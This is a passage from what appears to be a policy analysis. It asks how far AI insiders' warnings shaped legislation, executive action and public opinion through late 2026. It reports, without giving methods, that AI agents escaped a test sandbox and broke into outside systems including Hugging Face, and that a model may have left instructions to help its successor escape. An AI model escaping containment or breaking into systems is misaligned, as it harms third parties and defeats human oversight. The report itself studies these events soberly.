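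The 2024 signatories did not influence this, because the directive is five years older than their letter and the European Parliament had already approved the AI Act, including the article that applies the directive to it, in March 2024. They could more plausibly have influenced the code of practice, which came a year after the letter. Under its safety chapter, a healthy attitude to risk includes not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. But that could have come from the directive as easily as from the letter.

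The directive protects people who report breaches of law, so in principle it has the gap that the 2024 signatories complained about. The AI Act narrows this gap by obliging developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher who believes her employer has ignored such a risk can now report it as a possible breach. The larger difficulty is that most frontier developers employ their researchers mainly in the United States, and someone dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

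### The laws compared

The last column gives the confidence that insiders changed the result named in it.

| Law or bill | Insider role | Strongest rival cause | Outcome | Confidence in an insider effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Anthropic sought amendments; over 100 employees asked for a signature | For the veto, opposition from industry and members of Congress | Vetoed, September 2024 | High that Anthropic changed the text; no sign that the employees affected the decision |
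| California SB 53 | *A Right to Warn* described a gap in the law; Anthropic endorsed the bill | Wiener's earlier bill and the governor's expert report | Signed, September 2025 | Moderate for protecting reports of lawful dangers; low for passage |
| New York RAISE Act | Endorsement by Hinton | SB 53 as a model | Signed in weaker form, December 2025 | Low |
| Illinois SB 315 | No clear role | Imitation of California and New York | Signed, July 2026 | None for the warnings of July to September 2026; unknown for earlier ones |
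| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No clear role | Advocacy by Fathom for SB 813; the sponsors' work since 2025 | Signed, September 2026 | None for Coxon; low for others |
| New York City package | Testimony by Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner | Menin's existing plans and the break-ins by AI agents | No vote known by early December 2026 | Moderate for attention and timing; low for most of the text |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Some insiders signed the pause letter | ChatGPT and provisions that governments had already drafted | In force; duties apply since August 2025 | Low to moderate for the Parliament's position; low for the final rules |
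| EU whistleblower protection | None before adoption | The 2019 directive | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | None for the law; low for the code of practice |

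## Congress and the White House

As of early December 2026, nobody can trace the passage or wording of any federal statute to an insider's warning. The closest case is a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which grew out of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements and has not yet received a vote. Presidents have done more than Congress, but mainly through unenforceable agreements and orders that the next president can cancel. To explain their actions, officials cited demonstrations, company briefings and break-ins by AI agents more often than letters or resignations.

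### The hearings and executive order of 2023

On 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the pause letter, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He suggested creating an agency to license the most capable models. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it, and Altman said he loved his current job. On 25 July Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks.

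That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law with a licensing body much like the one Altman had described. The outline's timing and content are consistent with insider influence, but Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the AI companies, had also called for an agency at the May hearing. Congress did not pass a law based on the outline.

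President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and share the results of its safety tests. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy, jobs and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

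The White House already knew about the biological risks when Amodei testified. Four days earlier, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had promised the administration that they would test their models for such dangers. The companies may have raised the subject in private, since the White House had met four of their chief executives in May.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press a different explanation. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Reed's account included neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, though he may have preferred a good anecdote to a full explanation. Insiders' warnings probably made AI seem more urgent that year, but there is little evidence that they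 determined what the order required.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so whatever insiders had contributed to it lasted less than 15 months.

### Four witnesses and a whistleblower bill

On 17 September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from four former AI company insiders. William Saunders had done research at OpenAI and signed *A Right to Warn*. Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's AI ethics team, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, though she was never an employee, and had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

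Saunders made the claim that was easiest to check, that for long periods weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. He asked for a safe way for employees to contact the government. Toner also wanted protection for whistleblowers, as well as compulsory disclosure, outside audits and research on measuring what AI can do. Harris favoured licensing and legal liability, and Mitchell wanted developers to document their training data and the likely uses of their systems.

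Of these requests, whistleblower protection has come closest to becoming its own law. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. His office said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged staff from reporting dangers to the federal government.

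Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had made the same complaint to the SEC in July 2024. Grassley had a copy and wrote to OpenAI on 1 August asking for its agreements. That was more than six weeks before the hearing, so the four witnesses cannot have given him the idea. But they may have helped him find support, since U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists Hawley, the senior Republican at the hearing, among the sponsors.

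Grassley has promoted whistleblower laws since the 1980s and might have reached AI eventually. But in *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, published by his office, he said the whistleblowers he deals with are mostly in government. The OpenAI complaint probably explains why he turned to the AI industry when he did and why he gave exit agreements as his reason.

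The lawyer Stephen Kohn also connects the complaint to the bill. He represented an OpenAI whistleblower in 2024 and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill. He called insiders like the *A Right to Warn* signatories "the heart and soul of accountability". He is not neutral, but his involvement makes it less likely that the link between the complaint and the bill is a coincidence.

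The bill would protect two kinds of disclosure, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains.

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let others, including foreign entities, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology.
- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.

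The first category closely matches Saunders's testimony. It also matches the complaint of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him partly over a memo to its board about foreign theft, a claim the company denies. The match is only weak evidence, because many senators were already worried about Chinese espionage.

The second category would meet the main complaint in *A Right to Warn*, that the law protects only people who report illegal acts. Its wording has an older source. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger. They prefer this standard to the one in California's SB 53, which requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

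The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect former employees. It would cover independent contractors too, according to Legal 500 and Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, although Sayidali and colleagues describe that coverage as an addition in a later version. Schweller (2025) reports in *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* that an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to court and seek double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away.

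The bill offers no reward and does not cover public statements, only reports to the authorities, to Congress and within the company. Jacob Coxon's post on X would therefore probably have fallen outside it. A general belief that the industry is reckless might also be too vague to count as a specific danger.

The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Chuck Grassley does not chair, has to approve his AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also tried to pass nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

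In late September Grassley asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote if no senator objects, but the attempt failed. Legal 500 does not name the objector. Lau and colleagues write that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, so if Grassley's was one of them, a member of his own party stopped it.

The bill was still pending on 5 November and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The House has passed its own defence bill, which would protect people who report AI incidents within the Pentagon's programmes. If the final defence bill includes Grassley's amendment, it will be the first federal statute with a clause that insiders can plausibly claim credit for.

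### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped from their closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said it had deliberately left certain safeguards off for the test. The companies, not a whistleblower, made the incident public. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its role five days later.

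The dates below come mainly from Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility; Senator Mark Warner introduces the Secure AI Development Act |
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
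| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during tests |
| 10 August | House Democrats ask for hearings on the incidents |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |

Warner's bill would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. Neither the employees' letter nor Coxon can have influenced either bill.

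The break-in also deserves only limited credit for the bills. Warner introduced his on the day of OpenAI's admission, and his staff could hardly have drafted a testing framework in the five days since Hugging Face's announcement. The incident may have affected the bill's timing or how much notice it got, but probably not its content. Lieu and Moran had only two more days. Warnings from earlier years could have influenced either bill, but it is impossible to tell from the dates alone.

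In August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, relied directly on the incidents in three letters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). In one, they asked Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings at which the companies' chief executives would testify under oath. They sent the other two to OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked OpenAI, among other questions, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. But a minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena, so the companies did not have to answer.

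The effects of incidents and of insiders' warnings are partly connected. Some OpenAI employees had warned that nobody was supervising model tests closely enough, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to a New York Times report of 29 September that Lau and colleagues cite. A committee would have had trouble judging such a warning before the July break-in, but afterwards it could compare what staff had said with what happened. Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident to show a gap in the law, since it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had reported the risk to the government beforehand.

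### What lawmakers cited in September

Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies changed what Congress talked about. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), several new bipartisan efforts appeared within a week. Members also renewed their push for older bills, and Lieu suggested a select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. This is good evidence of an effect on Congress's attention and some evidence of one on its agenda.

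When the same lawmakers argued for particular bills, though, they often cited something other than insiders' warnings. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, which would create a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. They had heard Altman, Amodei and Saunders warn them in person, but they relied on the agents' break-ins to make their case.

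Senator Marsha Blackburn opened her article *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026) by quoting Coxon's post and calling his message "far from surprising", citing the July incidents. She then discussed chatbots that harm children, copied voices and electricity prices, along with bills she had already written on those subjects. Coxon's post gave her a topical opening, but she would have wanted most of her programme without it.

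Kennedy, who had questioned Altman in 2023, now had a bill requiring an off switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. He warned about self-improving AI, which was also Coxon's main fear. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul thought such a broad rule might cover search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

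More serious negotiations were taking place among John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. Reuters reported on 11 September that they were also debating how a court might block the release of a model. The talks had reached that level of detail three days after Coxon's post, so they had probably started before it.

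By 16 September, Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Johnson planned no action in the House before a six-week recess. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026). A warning that arrived three weeks before a recess could attract attention but left little time to pass legislation.

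Trump's opposition made the negotiators' task harder. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax". He also asked when leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them into bankruptcy. He treated such a request as suspicious, although in signalling theory a request is more credible if it would hurt the person making it.

Hawley distrusted the executives for a different reason, though their warnings had made him more interested in regulating them. At a hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He objected that executives who warned of it also wanted an exemption from antitrust law and a part in writing the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He proposed holding companies and users liable for recklessly designing or deploying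 agents.

The Senate can pass AI bills by unanimous consent, as it did in January 2026 with the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The vote came after xAI's chatbot Grok produced such images on a large scale. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) call the scandal the catalyst in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but the text predated it, since the Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024. Although the bill addressed harm to identifiable victims, offered a narrow remedy and drew no objection in the Senate, the House still had to act on it.

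Voters gave Congress another reason to regulate AI, but many were worried about electricity bills. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to stop data centres from raising households' energy costs. Senate Democrats then blocked it because it was optional for the states, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Public anger about AI can produce nearly unanimous votes in one chamber on a subject the best-known insiders rarely mention.

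### The fight over preemption

Disputes over preemption test the prediction that insiders are better at defending existing laws than at obtaining new ones. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the provision in The New York Times in June, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

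The order of events is consistent with Amodei having influenced the vote, but 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the provision. Blackburn, who abandoned a compromise the night before the vote, wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians. The Senate would probably have voted the same way if no insider had spoken out.

In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome. The order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money, including broadband grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot override state laws and that only Congress can do so, through legislation.

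In 2026, lawmakers negotiating a federal AI safety law tied it to preemption of state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, undergo two outside audits a year and report serious incidents. In return, it would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, suspending the new safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Senate negotiators discussed a similar exchange.

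Insiders were on both sides of the debate over federal AI legislation. In October 2026, Anthropic privately gave congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden SB 53, the California law it had endorsed a year earlier. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, under the draft, the government could have asked a court to block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the existing bipartisan bill. Anthropic then said it would revise the preemption clause and reconsider the thresholds. A company's draft bill gives lawmakers text they can use, which a public letter seldom does, but this one would have weakened a protection already in force.

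### Private warnings and voluntary promises

The White House responded to private warnings more quickly than to public ones. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on its most advanced model. Lau and Frame report that, according to officials familiar with the discussions, the briefing increased national security concerns, and that by May the White House was drafting an order on the review of new models. Trump postponed it that month but signed an order on 2 June. It asked developers to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners, though they could refuse.

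In this case, officials themselves linked a company's warning to a government action, which they have not done for any open letter since 2023. The warning also concerned an existing model that the government could test.

About two weeks later the administration took binding action. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that the flaw was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. The government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic cut off public access worldwide because it could not tell which users were foreign. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

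Jassy counts as an insider because Amazon develops AI. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so his motives are hard to judge. His warning was private and specific, and it reached an official whose colleagues could act without Congress. Members of both parties then asked what the legal basis was, and Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could have a new model.

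Trump returned to voluntary measures on September 29, when he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Seventeen days before the signing, Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The similarity suggests his proposal had some influence, though California's SB 1047 had included outside audits two years earlier. The fact that the accord is voluntary is a clearer sign of the companies' influence.

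In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. When Trump first raised the idea on 19 September, he blamed Democrats for the growing concern about AI and data centres and said his administration would not hinder the industry. He evidently had the election in mind and did not present the force as a response to Coxon or anyone else who had resigned.

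Federal agencies paid more attention to the incidents. On 16 October three of them published ten voluntary practices for testing advanced AI agents, such as limiting the agents' network access and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

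Axios reported that the commission's inquiry was under way before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, so the break-in may not have prompted the inquiry, but it has shaped the commission's questions. The commission also wanted Anthropic executives to testify, and unlike the House Democrats in August, it can compel answers.

### After the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lawmakers could read exit polls as a mandate on AI, though NBC's question combined AI with data centres. From January, Democrats will be able to call the hearings and issue the subpoenas that Casar could only request.

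It is less clear who in Congress will be in charge of AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own authority. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Insiders' warnings can do little to resolve a dispute like this, which could delay a bill for months.

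More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. They intend to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, a role that reflects the summer's incidents. The caucus cannot pass or block bills, but it gives insiders a group of members to contact.

Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the advanced AI bill she and Obernolte had been promoting, and might go ahead without him. Each reported change probably has a different cause.

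- The new version would override only those state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The election is the obvious explanation, because Trahan no longer needs as many Republican votes in the House.
- It would require companies to report more safety incidents, which fits the break-ins.
- It would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Both *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon had concentrated on this danger.

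Of the provisions in federal bills, the audits of self-improvement are the most likely to have been influenced by the 2026 warnings. The timing is consistent with that influence and the subject is fairly distinctive, but Amodei had already proposed in June that governments test for autonomous self-improvement, and no published drafting note shows where Trahan got the idea.

Amodei endorsed chip-export controls that lawmakers hoped to add to the defence bill. Support for the controls also grew in November because of a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China.

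Trump said in September that the government already had the powers it needed, which suggests he would veto a new safety law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted for the FRONTIER Act, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

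## Media attention, polls and survey experiments

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention than earlier insiders' warnings, but opinion hardly moved on the one question that Reuters and Ipsos asked both just before and just after it. Most Americans already said in 2025 polls that they feared AI. Many voted against data centres in November 2026, but nobody can say how many of them feared that people would lose control of AI.

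### How much attention each warning got

Jan Leike's post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views on X, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon's post had over 115 million views when Mills wrote about him the day after he posted it. About a week later it had passed 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, so roughly two-thirds of those views came in the first day or so. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures overstate how many people read the posts. They also depend on how widely the platform showed each post.

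People also looked for information. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, reports that views of Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. A book co-written by Nate Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, sold more copies that Wednesday than it usually sells in a week. Two parents at a school hockey game asked Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, what was going on. Looking up an article takes more effort than scrolling past a post, so the Wikipedia figure is better evidence of interest than the view count, though the page's audience may still be small if it was small before the rise.

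Every warning also had to share the news with other events.

| Warning | Published figure | Other AI news at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 signatures | GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier; Italy blocked ChatGPT that week |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 signatures by the next day | Geoffrey Hinton had left Google that month; Nvidia's market value touched $1 trillion the same day |
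| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million views | OpenAI had launched GPT-4o that week; the story of its exit agreements broke the same day |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Other researchers were leaving; opinion was turning against data centres |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Over 170 million views in about a week | GPT-6 Astra had come out days earlier; Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day |

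These totals do not measure how long each rise lasted. Daily counts of news stories or searches would, but the published comparisons of the 2023 and 2024 warnings with Coxon's use totals. There is some indirect evidence for September 2026. Coxon's post spread mostly within a day. A week after it, Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing for the Center for AI Safety, still described public attention to AI risk as surging. On 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Interest in the subject therefore lasted at least twelve days, but by then people were reacting to Dario Amodei and Sam Altman as well as to Coxon.

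Lichtenberg argues that the reaction was so large mainly because the public was ready for it. When Hinton left Google in 2023, few people outside the industry had a grievance against AI. Three polling and tracking organisations found that opinion on data centres turned from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, adds the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's announcement of a mathematical result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Both explanations are plausible, but Coxon's post itself also differed from earlier ones. It made a blunter claim than Sharma's letter, and named colleagues backed it the same evening. A single reaction of this size is not enough evidence to tell how much each factor contributed.

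The reaction may also have been self-reinforcing. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Lichtenberg notes that a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one. Lawmakers should therefore not treat 170 million views as additional evidence that Coxon was right.

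Allies of the Trump administration suspected that a campaign was behind Coxon's post. The Wall Street Journal's exclusive story was arranged before he posted, and Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked advocacy groups to spread the post, which Lambert considers normal practice. Coxon told the Journal that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies, but that nobody expected such a response. Planning could explain why the post did well in its first few hours, but it is a poor explanation for the post getting nearly 28 times as many views as Leike's, since organisers had worked just as hard on the open letters.

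### Polls before and after September 2026

The longest useful series of polls comes from the Pew Research Center. In December 2022, 38 per cent of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure rose to 52 per cent by August 2023, then was 51 per cent in summer 2024 and 50 per cent in summer 2025. ChatGPT's first months, both 2023 letters and Hinton's resignation all came during the rise, so Pew's figures cannot separate their effects. The series shows no visible effect from the 2024 resignations at OpenAI.

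More recent polls asked directly about catastrophe. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* describes a much larger YouGov survey for Anthropic. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of Americans that the London firm Public First conducted for Politico after Coxon's post. The Straits Times reported the Reuters/Ipsos results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out ten days later, followed by an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

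| Date | Pollster and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News, 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI destroys humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Oct 2025 | The same | Likelihood that people can no longer control AI | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | YouGov for Anthropic, 51,993 people aged 16 or over | Fears about AI | Job loss first, at 64%; rogue AI last, at 27% |
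| Nov–Dec 2025 | The same | Trust in AI companies to make the right decisions | 15% |
| 13–15 Sept 2026 | Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| 13–15 Sept 2026 | The same | Pausing AI development | 48% for a pause, 31% for carrying on |
| To 20 Sept 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad |
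| 30 Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac | AI as a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| 8 Oct 2026 | AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

The 20-point difference between the 53 per cent of October 2025 and the 73 per cent of September 2026 does not show a rise, because people can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent may well be concerned. Evan Hubinger's estimate, a little above 10 per cent, would put him among those who told YouGov that the destruction of humanity was unlikely. The low figure for rogue AI in Anthropic's survey is also compatible with the high ones elsewhere, because a person can think a disaster possible and still worry more about losing their job.

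Reuters and Ipsos repeated one question. In August 2026, 36 per cent of respondents said AI was having a negative effect on society, and by 20 September 39 per cent did, the highest figure since the pollsters first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin of error on the difference between the two is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

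A rise of 3 points is within that margin, so it could be due to chance alone, but the real rise could also be several points. The warnings did not transform the public's view of AI's overall effect in twelve days, even though most people had heard about the calls for a slowdown. Many already had an opinion that Coxon's post would only confirm. However, YouGov reported that month that *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, after what it called a series of warnings that week.

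Support for slowing AI is broad but less firm than the headline figures suggest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its September poll as showing that respondents wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. The 7-point gap between Reuters/Ipsos's question on slowing and Politico's on pausing is consistent with this. The parties differ less than on most subjects. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and 58 per cent of the left and 44 per cent of the right supported a pause.

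None of the published results from these polls measures whether people believed Coxon, Hubinger or any other insider. The nearest substitute is trust in institutions. Only 15 per cent of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, and most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Pew found in October 2024 that 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. The wording of the questions differs too much for a strict comparison, but an insider is probably more credible when described as a researcher than as an executive. Distrust of the companies could lead some people to discount a resigning researcher because she worked for one of them, and others to believe her because she has turned against it.

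### What the November exit polls can tell us

In an NBC News exit poll after the midterm elections, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. People now often cite the combined 56 per cent as a mandate to regulate AI. Reports of the poll differ on the question's subject. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* gives it as "AI and data centers", but *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, mentions only data centres.

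The question was double-barrelled, which is survey researchers' term for asking about two things at once. A voter who feared extinction and a voter whose electricity bill had doubled could both have answered "crucial". A builder who hoped for work on a new data centre could have too, because the question measured how much the subject mattered to voters, not which side they took. The 56 per cent therefore shows little about how many voters feared a loss of control.

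In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults by a group of academics, 65 per cent opposed building a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the reasons people wrote in their own words.

- Harm to the environment, such as the use of scarce water: 28 per cent
- Noise and other harm to the quality of life: 15 per cent
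- Distrust of AI and the AI industry: 13 per cent
- Higher utility bills: 10 per cent

The third group would include fear of losing control, but also anger at billionaires or worry about jobs. The survey came before Coxon's post, so that group may have grown by November. People asked about a nearby building may also answer with concerns about noise and water, so the survey may understate how many people feared AI itself.

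CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. This correlation does not show whether fear of AI turned people against data centres or whether living near a loud one turned them against AI.

Local ballot measures have the same limitation. Voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 contests with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. None of them concerned the training of AI models. A pollster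 could fill the gap by asking voters, before mentioning data centres, how much the risk of losing control of AI affected their choice.

### Experiments on messages and messengers

Polls cannot easily show how a warning affects the people who hear it, because people who follow AI news differ in other ways from those who don't. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each participant reads.

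The largest study to use survey experiments on warnings about AI tested the complaint by Timnit Gebru and others that the pause letter's talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

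This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about so much. Emma Hoes is also unlikely to be biased in favor of the extinction warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post that welcomes her result, complains that she dismissed such fears as "sci-fi doom". The University of Zurich quotes her more careful conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

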